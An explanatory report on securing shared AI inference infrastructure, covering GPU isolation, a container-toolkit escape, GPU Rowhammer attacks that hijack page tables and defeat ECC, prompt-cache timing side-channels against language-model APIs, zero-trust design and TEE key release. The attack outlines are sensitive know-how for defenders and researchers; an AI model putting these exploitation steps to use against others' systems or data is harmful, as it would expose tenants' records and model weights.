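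With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU, and their data stays in its memory between turns. Only the GPU's page tables, which translate each program's addresses into physical ones, stop one program from reading another's data. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) is similar but runs the programs at the same time.

Containers separate software on the CPU side by giving each container its own files and settings, but all the containers on a machine use the same operating system kernel and GPU driver. An operator can give a container a whole GPU, a partition or a time slice. The table ranks typical arrangements from most to least isolated, and each row adds something that tenants share.

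| Arrangement | What tenants also share | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Network and building | Altered firmware left for the next customer |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Hypervisor, CPU and server memory | Estimating answer length from memory delays |
| MIG partition | The GPU's link to the CPU and some internal circuits | Estimating prompt length |
| Time-slicing or MPS | All of the GPU's memory and cores | Flipping bits in another tenant's data |
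| Containers on a time-sliced GPU | Operating system kernel and GPU driver | Container escape |
| One model server for several customers | The program and often its KV cache | Timing the cache |

The two attacks described in the previous section estimate lengths but do not recover text, and researchers have shown the first only between ordinary processes. Attacks on the weaker arrangements can expose or change the data itself.

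### Escaping a container

In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a serious flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator privileges. The helper took some of its settings from the container's image, which the customer supplies, including a standard Linux setting that tells a program to load an extra library when it starts. A malicious customer could point this setting at a library in the image, and the helper would then run the customer's code as the host's administrator.

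From there the attacker could read or change the data and models of every other container on the machine. Nvidia rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters. Administrators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the helper instead.

The flaw was an ordinary programming mistake, not a flaw in the GPU's hardware. It was so damaging because nothing else isolates containers once the kernel or the privileged software around it is compromised. Wiz advised operators to put a stronger boundary between tenants, such as a virtual machine, rather than rely on containers alone.

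### Data left in GPU memory

In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear the small, fast memory that their cores use as a workspace, so one program could read what the previous one had left there. On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes during a single query to a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

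The manufacturers released fixes that clear the memory, though not for every older device, and AMD made its fix an optional mode. Nvidia's GPUs did not have the flaw. Data left in their main memory also seems less exposed, since *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that Nvidia's software overwrites freed memory with zeros. The hospital is therefore unlikely to leak records this way on a current Nvidia server, but clearing memory after use doesn't protect data still in use.

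### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away and needs refreshing many times per second. The Rowhammer attack repeatedly opens one row of memory cells, which makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker never accesses the neighbouring row, so page tables don't prevent these flips.

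Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary server memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first demonstrated it on a discrete GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. A GPU takes about four times as long as a CPU to read memory, which is too slow for one thread to flip bits, so the attack used many threads in parallel and reached nearly 500,000 row activations per refresh period.

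The memory also has a defence that tries to spot frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early. The researchers overwhelmed it by also opening decoy rows. If an attacker spreads 500,000 openings over 24 rows, each row gets about 21,000, which is more than the roughly 11,000 that typically flipped vulnerable cells in later tests on 16 cards of the same model.

GPUHammer produced only eight bit flips across four banks of memory, but a single flip in each of five image-recognition models reduced their accuracy by 56% to 80%. Many models store weights as 16-bit numbers, in which five bits hold an exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768.

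### From one bit to the whole server

Three papers presented in May 2026 used such bit flips to take control of the machine. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, came from the University of North Carolina, Georgia Tech and a university in Abu Dhabi. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, came from Clemson, Purdue and three other institutions. *GPUBreach* came from the University of Toronto, as did *GPUHammer*.

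All three attacks target the GPU's page tables, which are in the same memory as users' data. They differ in detail but follow the same outline:

1. The attacker fills the area where the driver normally puts page tables, so that it places new ones beside the attacker's own data.
2. The attacker hammers nearby rows until a bit flips in an address inside a page table. Page 4 (binary 0100) might become page 6 (0110), for example.
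3. The attacker has arranged for another page table to be at page 6, and can now write to it like ordinary data.
4. By editing that table, the attacker can reach any address in the GPU's memory.

Each page table entry also has a field that shows whether its address is in the GPU's memory or the server's. Changing that field lets the GPU read and write the server's memory too. Once Hu and colleagues had found a suitable bit, they gained this access in 63 seconds on average.

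The IOMMU should prevent the last step. GDDRHammer and GeForge can attack the host only when it is off, but GPUBreach works even when it is on. The GPU must still be able to write to some memory it shares with its driver, and the driver used a message length from that memory without checking it. A false length made the driver write past the end of a buffer, which the researchers used to gain administrator access to the host. They found dozens of places where the driver accepted unchecked data from the GPU. Nvidia can fix these driver flaws in software, but not the underlying weakness in the memory.

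Lin and colleagues also tried more targeted attacks on other users of the GPU. They recovered a private key from Nvidia's library for quantum-resistant cryptography in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key was in memory for less than a millisecond each time. Nvidia clears memory, which helped them because the newly zeroed pages showed where the victim had stored its data. They also copied the weights of a running language model.

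Tampering with a model's computation is harder to notice than theft. In tests, changing one instruction in cuBLAS, an Nvidia library for matrix arithmetic, reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their speed changed by less than 7%. The weights stayed the same, so a hospital that checked their hash would not detect the change. However, anyone reading the answers would notice such a large drop in accuracy, and the tests don't show whether an attacker could make a medical model wrong only occasionally.

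### Which GPUs are vulnerable

Hu and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards but on none of eight RTX 6000 cards from the next generation, Ada. GeForge also worked on the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, where it caused 1,171 bit flips, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

Until August 2026, the standard advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so the hardware can correct errors. On these cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. It is usually off by default on GDDR6 cards, and GPUBreach found two cloud providers renting them out with ECC off.

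*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC isn't enough protection. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor opens the rows next to the target far more often, and avoids a GPU optimisation that merges repeated reads. The table shows how many more bits this flipped on the same model of card.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off |
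|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

More flips also make the attack faster. Taking over an A6000 with GPUHammer's method took almost 22 hours, nearly all of it spent looking for usable flips. With GPUThor it took 1.1 minutes.

Nvidia's ECC can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three can cause a wrong repair. As a simplified example, suppose the memory stores each bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the hardware reads 0001 and correctly restores 0000. If two flip, it reads 0011, which is equally close to 0000 and 1111, so it reports an error. If three flip, it reads 0111 and wrongly changes it to 1111. On the real card, three flips likewise made the hardware change a fourth bit and count the result as a successful repair.

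With ECC on, GPUThor caused one undetected memory error and 94 detected ones on an A6000. The undetected error was enough to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors could also be exploited, but only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped it and the remaining steps took less than one millisecond. Preparing the attack took four days on a machine with no other tenants, so it would be harder on a busy shared server.

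Crashing the GPU is much easier. Each detected error stops every program on the card and forces a reset. The team could cause about one such error an hour and estimates that this would make a cloud server unavailable for about five and a half hours a day.

Data-centre GPUs are less exposed to Rowhammer, and ECC is only part of the reason. The same team found no flips on Nvidia's A10, A30, L4 or L40. The A30 uses HBM, as do the A100 and H100. When GPUBreach appeared, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU with HBM. From the A100 onward, server GPUs can also limit a detected error to the program it affects, which makes it harder for an attacker to crash other tenants' programs.

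These GPUs may still be vulnerable. Bits have flipped in HBM2 chips on a laboratory test bench, and GPUThor's patterns may not suit the defences in other memory. Lin and colleagues expect that a triple flip would still get past the error correction on newer server GPUs.

According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with other measures: turning on the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It says a driver update alone can't fully solve the problem. The model company should therefore avoid sharing RTX A-series workstation cards with strangers, even with ECC on.

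### Timing a shared cache

Customers can also share a single model server, as users of most public AI services do. When two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the KV cache from the first and process only the rest of the second. This saves a lot of computation because many prompts begin with the same long instructions. But if the server uses one cache for all its customers, anyone can test whether someone else recently sent a particular text by sending it themselves and timing the response.

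Suppose the server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second and adds a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds. An attacker has a copy of a 2,000-token referral letter and wants to know whether the hospital has submitted it. If the letter isn't in the cache, the first token of the answer arrives after

50 + 2,000/10,000 × 1,000 = 250 ms.

If all but the last 16 tokens are in the cache, it arrives after about 52 ms. The difference is easy to measure even over the internet.

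Guessing unknown text is harder. Servers often store the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and one extra matching block would save only 1.6 ms in this example. Normal variation in network delay could easily hide that difference. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because the attacker's own request puts the guess in the cache, making every later attempt fast whether or not the guess was right. The attacker has to wait until the server discards that block and the hospital sends the text again. So the text most at risk is short, predictable and sent often by the hospital, such as a form with a patient's name near the top.

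Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial services for this leak in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users. At least five made changes after the researchers contacted them.

The simplest fix is a separate cache for each user, but then the server has to process common text again for each one. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), Kexin Chu and colleagues found that this adds up to 38.9% to the time before the first token. They propose sharing only text that software classifies as harmless. This blocked 94% to 97% of attacks in their tests, but the remaining 3% to 6% is hard to accept for patient records.

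A cache for each customer organisation is a better compromise. The hospital's staff could still benefit from each other's requests, and outsiders would learn nothing from the cache. vLLM, a popular model server, supports this by mixing a secret value for each customer into the cache's index. The main drawback is the extra memory it needs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores 128 kilobytes per token, so a 2,000-token set of standard instructions takes up about 260 megabytes. Fifty customers with separate copies would need 13 gigabytes.

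### What a TEE would have prevented

The container escape gives an attacker control of the host, which is the threat confidential VMs are designed for. If the hospital's model server ran in its own confidential VM, the attacker could not read its memory directly, but could still try the side-channel and firmware attacks described in earlier sections. A TEE would not help if the model company ran several customers' containers inside one confidential VM, because the escape would then happen entirely inside the TEE.

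GPU confidential computing would also stop another tenant from reading leftover data or hammering the hospital's memory, mostly because it gives each GPU to a single VM. An operator can get much of this benefit without a TEE through GPU pass-through. Confidential mode doesn't encrypt GPU memory, so it offers no obvious protection from hostile code in the same VM. The GPUBreach paper lists its attack's effect in confidential mode as unknown.

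If another tenant used Rowhammer to take over the host through a different GPU, the hospital's confidential VM, unlike an ordinary virtual machine, should still keep its memory encrypted and inaccessible to that GPU.

A TEE does not prevent cache timing attacks, because the attacker is an authorised customer, the server works as intended, and anyone who sends a prompt can measure the response time. Attestation could help indirectly if the measured software and settings included a separate cache for each customer, because a customer such as a hospital could then check this before sending any records.

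## Zero-trust architecture for shared AI infrastructure

Separate caches keep customers apart only if the server can identify which customer sent each request. Older company networks relied largely on network location to identify senders, so anyone who got past the firewall could reach most of the systems behind it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the alternative, zero trust, as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions on each request, with the fewest privileges needed, on a network that an attacker may already have entered.

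### NIST's model

NIST lists seven tenets:

1. Treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect.
2. Secure all communication, including traffic inside the organisation's own network.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. Base each decision on a policy that considers the requester's identity, the state of their device and their usual behaviour.
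5. Monitor the security of every device and trust none of them by default.
6. Authenticate and authorise before allowing access, and keep checking during the session.
7. Collect data about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security.

NIST calls these tenets the ideal goal and accepts that an organisation may not fully implement all of them. Three components apply them. The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any credential the session needs. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and passes traffic only when the administrator allows it.

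Suppose a doctor asks the model to summarise a record. The hospital's gateway, the enforcement point, forwards the request for a decision. The policy engine checks the doctor's identity and role, and whether the doctor's laptop has current security updates. If the engine approves the request, the policy administrator issues a credential valid for 15 minutes and the gateway makes the connection. If the laptop shows signs of infection five minutes later, the engine can withdraw its approval and the gateway ends the connection.

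NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point the implicit trust zone, and compares it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and isn't checked again. Zero trust aims to make this zone as small as possible. On an ordinary rented server, the zone still includes the hypervisor and the people who run it, however strict the enforcement point is. A TEE is meant to remove them from the zone.

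### Where the trust goes

The word "zero" is misleading because a zero-trust system still requires trusting some parties. NIST says that uncertainty about access decisions can't be eliminated. Whoever runs the identity system can issue a valid credential in any doctor's name, and whoever writes the policy can let in the wrong person by mistake or on purpose. A TEE adds the hardware manufacturer to the parties that must be trusted. Schneier says that TEEs separate the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it.

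NVIDIA has published a reference design for running a company's private model on infrastructure that someone else controls. It calls this "a zero-trust operating model", but its *Trust & Threat Model* names seven parties and lists what the others must trust each one to do. The table applies five of these parties to the hospital example.

| Party | What the others trust it to do | What it should not get |
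|---|---|---|
| Model company | Define the approved software | The hospital's stored data and operational logs |
| Hospital | Decide which data enters and what the logs keep | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Cloud operator | Start the VM correctly and keep it available | Weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Measure the system correctly and fix flaws | The real model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
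| Operator of the key service | Apply the release policy and keep records | Control of the host or the VM, by default |

The other two are the application's developer and its users. The processor manufacturers are not among the seven, although the whole design depends on them.

### The layers of a shared GPU cluster

NIST worked with 24 collaborators on *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a voluntary guide with example systems for ordinary organisations. A GPU cluster needs the same controls, but its programs move between machines and its customers may control whole servers.

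**Workload identity.** On a shared cluster, a network address is poor evidence of which program is running. SPIFFE, an open standard, instead gives each running program a name and a short-lived certificate. In a common setup, an agent on each machine inspects details such as the program's container image, then obtains the certificate from a central server. The operator controls the machine and could therefore trick the agent into obtaining the model server's identity for a different program. To prevent this, the agent has to run inside the confidential VM, and the central server should issue certificates only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Kubernetes includes the workload's identity in the attestation evidence.

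**Mutual authentication.** Ordinary TLS verifies only the server's identity, but mutual TLS also verifies the client's. The model server can therefore refuse another tenant's program even if both are on the same network. An attacker who copies a program's private key can still impersonate that program until its certificate expires.

NIST describes network segmentation as putting a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources. A GPU cluster has two networks to segment this way, a front-end network for users' requests and a faster back-end network that links GPUs in different servers. Strict rules on the front-end network don't protect the back-end network. A gateway also controls only the traffic that passes through it, so it doesn't protect two tenants in the same segment from each other.

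A tenant who rents a whole machine controls its operating system and could switch off any firewall running there. Operators therefore enforce network rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and software. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) treats the host as untrusted. The tenant sees an ordinary network card, and administrators manage the DPU over a separate network. NVIDIA says that in a newer design, BlueField Astra, one DPU controls all traffic to and from a server, including the back-end network, and that tenants can neither see nor change the settings. An intruder who took over the DPU or its management network would control all of those rules. NVIDIA's guide includes a default password, which it has administrators replace at the start of setup.

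A DPU protects the operator and the other tenants from the machine the model company rents, but it doesn't protect the hospital from the operator, who owns the DPU. The same guide describes how to install Argus, a service that looks for attacks by reading parts of the host's memory without the host's involvement. That is useful on an ordinary server, but a confidential VM is supposed to block such reads.

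**Keys and storage.** If each tenant has separate keys, a leaked key or a disk attached to the wrong machine exposes only one tenant's data. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* does not cover network or storage security, so the application has to encrypt its own traffic and stored data. Logs are easy to overlook. The confidential VM in NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* has an unencrypted disk for application logs so that people can inspect them. If the model server logged a patient's name there, the operator could read it.

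Permanent administrator accounts are valuable to attackers. It is safer to give engineers access only for a particular task, after a colleague approves their request, with a credential that expires after perhaps an hour. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* goes further by disabling remote login to the confidential VM. *EnclaveX* assumes that a cluster administrator will get in anyway, so it gives keys only to the attested application and removes the guest kernel's functions for copying a program's memory. In tests with a language model, *EnclaveX*'s measures caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential VM and GPU.

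### Releasing the key to the weights

The model company can combine these controls when deciding whether to release the key that decrypts its weights. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines and add logging.

| Step | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| 1. The company builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. | An intruder in the build system adds code that copies the weights. |
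| 2. The operator puts the GPU in confidential mode and starts the VM. | The VM loads a malicious setting that the measurement doesn't cover. |
| 3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the VM returns evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its software. | The operator forges the evidence, for example with DDRop. |
| 4. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values. | The approved list still contains an old version with a known flaw. |
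| 5. The key service checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result, then sends the key. | Someone with permission to edit the policy approves their own program. |
| 6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory. | An attacker turns on debug mode or exploits a flaw in the model server. |
| 7. The model server accepts requests and logs each session. | The log records prompts, or an intruder deletes entries. |

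The build system is an attractive target because an intruder there can get malicious code approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a 2016 talk showing that tools for building SGX enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone able to alter that traffic could have replaced the tools. The paper also warns that if one party builds the image alone, the others can't be sure it matches the source code they reviewed. They need either a reproducible build or a careful comparison of the finished program with the source.

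The failures at steps 2 to 4 have occurred in a real product. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp in TEEs. Before launch, the auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high severity:

- The VM read some settings after its measurement. A malicious insider could have used the same Linux setting as in the Nvidia container escape to load extra code that copied messages.
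- The measurement did not cover the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A hypervisor could have invented a device with access to the VM's memory.
- The client believed the firmware version in the attestation report instead of checking it against AMD's signed certificate, so old, compromised firmware could have lied about its version.
- The report contained no fresh value from the client. An attacker who broke one TEE and stole its keys could have reused its report indefinitely.

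In the first two cases, the attestation report would have looked normal. Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. To fix the last problem described above, it added the client's TLS nonce to the report. This prevents the reuse of old reports, but Sardar and colleagues found that it doesn't stop relay attacks.

The old version at step 4 may also be one of the model company's own retired VM images, if that image's measurement is still on the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the name "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" for an attack that uses such an image to get the key.

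The hospital may also rely on more parties for verification than it expects. Intel recommends attesting the CPU and GPU together, but its verification service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and copies the result into its own report. A customer who chose Intel's service to avoid trusting the cloud provider therefore relies on Nvidia's service too.

### Where to keep the key

Step 5 depends on who can change the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

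The most convenient option is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already support rules that release keys only to attested VMs. But a thief who steals the password of the model company's cloud administrator can find the encrypted weights in storage, add a rule that grants access to the key, and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. The cloud provider could also bypass the rules, so this option weakens the promise that the provider can't read the weights.

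The company could instead run the service on its own machine, which would take the decision away from the cloud provider. An intruder on that machine could still make malicious policy edits, so the paper is too optimistic in saying that this setup eliminates the risk. The company would also have to secure the machine and check attestation reports correctly, which Meta's experience suggests is hard.

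The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Some confidential VMs have no safe place to store a key permanently, so the service may have to keep it in memory and never shut down. Without a backup, a power failure could destroy the key and make the encrypted weights useless.

For any of these, the company should require two people to approve a policy change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load a particularly dangerous model.

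### Refusing the key safely

The system should withhold the key whenever a check fails or can't finish. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists nine tests for this. In one, an approved VM receives a harmless test key. In others, testers change the VM's image or virtual processor count, take the GPU out of confidential mode, let a certificate expire or disconnect the key service, and confirm that the VM gets no key. For each decision, the company should record the verifier's result, the policy version and the requester's identity, but no patient data.

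This strictness can interrupt the hospital's service. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, updates to the firmware, driver or model server can change the evidence, so someone has to approve new values before the key service will accept them. If a server fails to restart at night because nobody approved the new values, staff will be tempted to bypass the check. The company should agree in advance with the hospital on an emergency procedure that does not release the key to an unverified machine.

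Withdrawing the key stops a server from starting, but a server that is already running still has the decrypted weights in memory. To remove a flawed version quickly, the company has to force a restart or make the server renew its permission at regular intervals.

### Private inference in practice

Several companies have applied these ideas to consumer services. In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for requests too large for its phones to process. It uses Apple's own server chips instead of SEV-SNP or TDX. Apple says the servers keep no user data after answering and that its staff cannot log in to see it. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips inside what the company describes as a sealed environment.

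Meta uses AMD's SEV-SNP with Nvidia's confidential GPUs. In May 2026 it extended Private Processing from WhatsApp features such as message summaries to Incognito Chat, a text-only chatbot. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta also plans Side Chat, which would give users private AI help with an ongoing WhatsApp conversation.

Anthropic's work so far is mainly a published design. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is researching and building ways to show that data is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. In the design, a small, auditable program loads the encrypted model and handles prompts. A simpler version is also permitted, in which the cloud provider decrypts prompts before passing them to the TEE. That version protects the model weights but not the hospital's records, so "confidential inference"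 in a contract could mean either version.

| System | What the user's device can verify | What the company publishes | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The server runs software listed in a public log | Every production build and some source code | Apple's chips, data centres and unpublished code |
| Google Private AI Compute | The server attests as part of Google's protected environment | A technical description and an outside review | Google's chips, software and data centres |
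| Meta Private Processing | The VM's measurement and AMD's patch level | An audit report and a log of authorised servers | AMD's and Nvidia's hardware, and Meta's physical security |
| Anthropic's design | The program in the TEE, if prompts are encrypted all the way to it | The design and its risks | Whether a given service follows the design |

Apple makes outside inspection easiest, but it designs the phone, the server chip and the software itself. Meta relies on other companies' chips, which divides trust among several companies but exposes Meta's system to the published attacks on SEV-SNP. Trail of Bits found that outsiders still had difficulty reproducing Meta's VM images to check them.

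None of these systems hides everything. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a similar commercial product, warns that an observer can still see when a customer sends a request, how large it is and which model it uses.

### The EFF's objection and the companies' case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, doubts that AI running in trusted execution environments (TEEs) belongs in private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) compare this approach with end-to-end encryption, which gives users a mathematical guarantee that the service's operator can't read their messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the user's phone, but some features need a company's server, and they question whether a TEE there solves the problem. EFF also wants AI built into devices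 to have no access to encrypted conversations unless users opt in, and it wants turning the AI off to be easy.

In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg summarises his article for the American Civil Liberties Union, which argues that confidential computing has shaky foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. He would run the AI on the user's own device. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* adds that people treat an AI assistant as their own, although it belongs to a company that controls access to the data.

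The companies argue that many people will use AI on servers anyway, and that a technical barrier protects them better than a promise. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, argues that someone who doesn't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details, and described the flaws it found as implementation mistakes.

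Some privacy advocates have also built such services. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. Marlinspike objects to AI companies watching their users in the name of safety. The companies do this partly to catch people who misuse their models, and a service that can't read conversations needs another way to catch them.

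The two sides are comparing TEEs with different alternatives. A TEE is clearly better than an ordinary server on which any administrator can read the prompts, but weaker than end-to-end encryption or a model on the user's phone. dkg's point about Meta is strong because Meta writes the app and the server software and controls the machines. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes attacks on a running memory bus, so SEV-SNP gives users little protection if Meta as a company decides to carry one out. Meta accepts only certain processors, which helps against an outsider with a stolen key but not against Meta.

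If an openly available model is good enough, the hospital can instead run it on its own servers and never send the records to anyone. According to NVIDIA's own comparison, this protects the customer's data but not the model company's property. Confidential computing matters most when the hospital needs a model whose owner won't share the weights.

### Protecting frontier weights

Companies that develop the most capable models also have to consider attacks by foreign governments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers a company should be able to withstand. The top two, SL4 and SL5, cover leading state-sponsored groups and the most capable nations.

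According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels where it is available, with three conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attacks. The key to the weights must be generated and stored inside a TEE. The code that uses the weights must be specified in advance, audited and signed.

A company can meet the last two conditions with careful engineering. Current server processors alone aren't enough to meet the first, because AMD and Intel exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, and researchers have shown that these attacks work. The company would need to add guards, locked equipment and hardware checks before installation. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search the system for unknown flaws, which seems sensible given how many of them researchers have since found in TEEs.

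If a model is trained on ordinary servers before its weights are put in a TEE, an unencrypted copy may remain on those servers, and a thief would much rather steal that copy than attack the protected one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying such copies once the encrypted version is ready or doing the final training inside a TEE.

Encrypted copies need protection too, because a thief can store them until someone finds a way to break the encryption. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, December 2026), written after news about encryption algorithms, says that better algorithms already exist but that industry has to adopt them urgently. Confidential computing uses cryptography for workload certificates and attestation signatures as well as for the weights. Replacing an algorithm in a web browser takes a software update, but an attestation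 key built into a processor may be much harder to change.

A TEE on the model servers does not protect the company's business systems, such as email and payroll. The people who approve key policies and software builds also use these systems, and an intruder who steals one of their accounts may be able to approve a malicious server. Zero-trust controls are more useful here because they can stop an intruder in a payroll program from reaching the key service.

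### Limiting the damage from one broken TEE

Cryptography and system design can reduce what an attacker gains from breaking a single TEE. One way is to stop attackers from choosing whose requests reach the broken server. sysdesign-wiki's *TEE-for-private-AI-inference* describes a common design in which requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. The requests carry anonymous credentials that show the user has permission without identifying them. The servers keep no records between requests and use temporary keys, so a later break doesn't expose earlier conversations.

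Suppose an attacker controls one of 1,000 servers and the service distributes requests at random. Each request then has a 0.1% chance of reaching that server. If the hospital sends 500 records a day, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The attacker would see one record every two days on average, instead of all 500 each day, but the hospital would keep losing records until someone found the broken server. This approach also requires many interchangeable servers, which a private model for one hospital may not have.

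The model company can protect its stored key by splitting it between two key services. It picks a random number *A* of the same length as the key *K* and calculates *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*. If *K* is 1011 and *A* is 0110, then *B* is 1101. One service stores *A* and the other stores *B*, and neither part alone reveals anything about the key. An attacker has to break into both services, which is harder if they have different administrators and run on different manufacturers' processors. The model server still has to combine the parts to use the weights, so the split doesn't help if the attacker breaks into that server.

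Secure aggregation protects the data that several organisations contribute to a shared model. Suppose three hospitals want to improve a model together without pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends a central server only the changes to the model, which the server adds up. Those changes can still reveal something about the patients. NVIDIA's FLARE guide describes running this training inside attested confidential VMs, but an attacker who broke the central server's TEE could read each hospital's changes unless the hospitals had hidden them before sending them.

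With secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One of them adds it to its contribution and the other subtracts it. Suppose the contributions are 12, 30 and 25, all arithmetic is modulo 100, and the secret numbers are 47 for hospitals 1 and 2, 80 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 66 for hospitals 2 and 3. They send

- hospital 1: 12 + 47 + 80 = 139, which becomes 39
- hospital 2: 30 − 47 + 66 = 49
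- hospital 3: 25 − 80 − 66 = −121, which becomes 79.

The server adds 39, 49 and 79 to get 167, which becomes 67. This is also the sum of 12, 30 and 25, because the secret numbers cancel out. An attacker inside the server's TEE sees only the three masked numbers and the total. But if hospitals 1 and 2 cooperated with the attacker, they could subtract their own numbers from the total and learn the third hospital's number. The protocol also needs a way to remove the leftover secret numbers if one hospital's connection fails.

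Secure aggregation works when the server needs only a sum, so it can't hide a patient's record from a model that must read the record to summarise it. Multiparty computation could in principle hide the record by having several servers compute on separate pieces of it, none of which reveals anything on its own. Schneier groups this method with homomorphic encryption as expensive and esoteric, and neither is yet fast enough to run a large language model in everyday hospital use.
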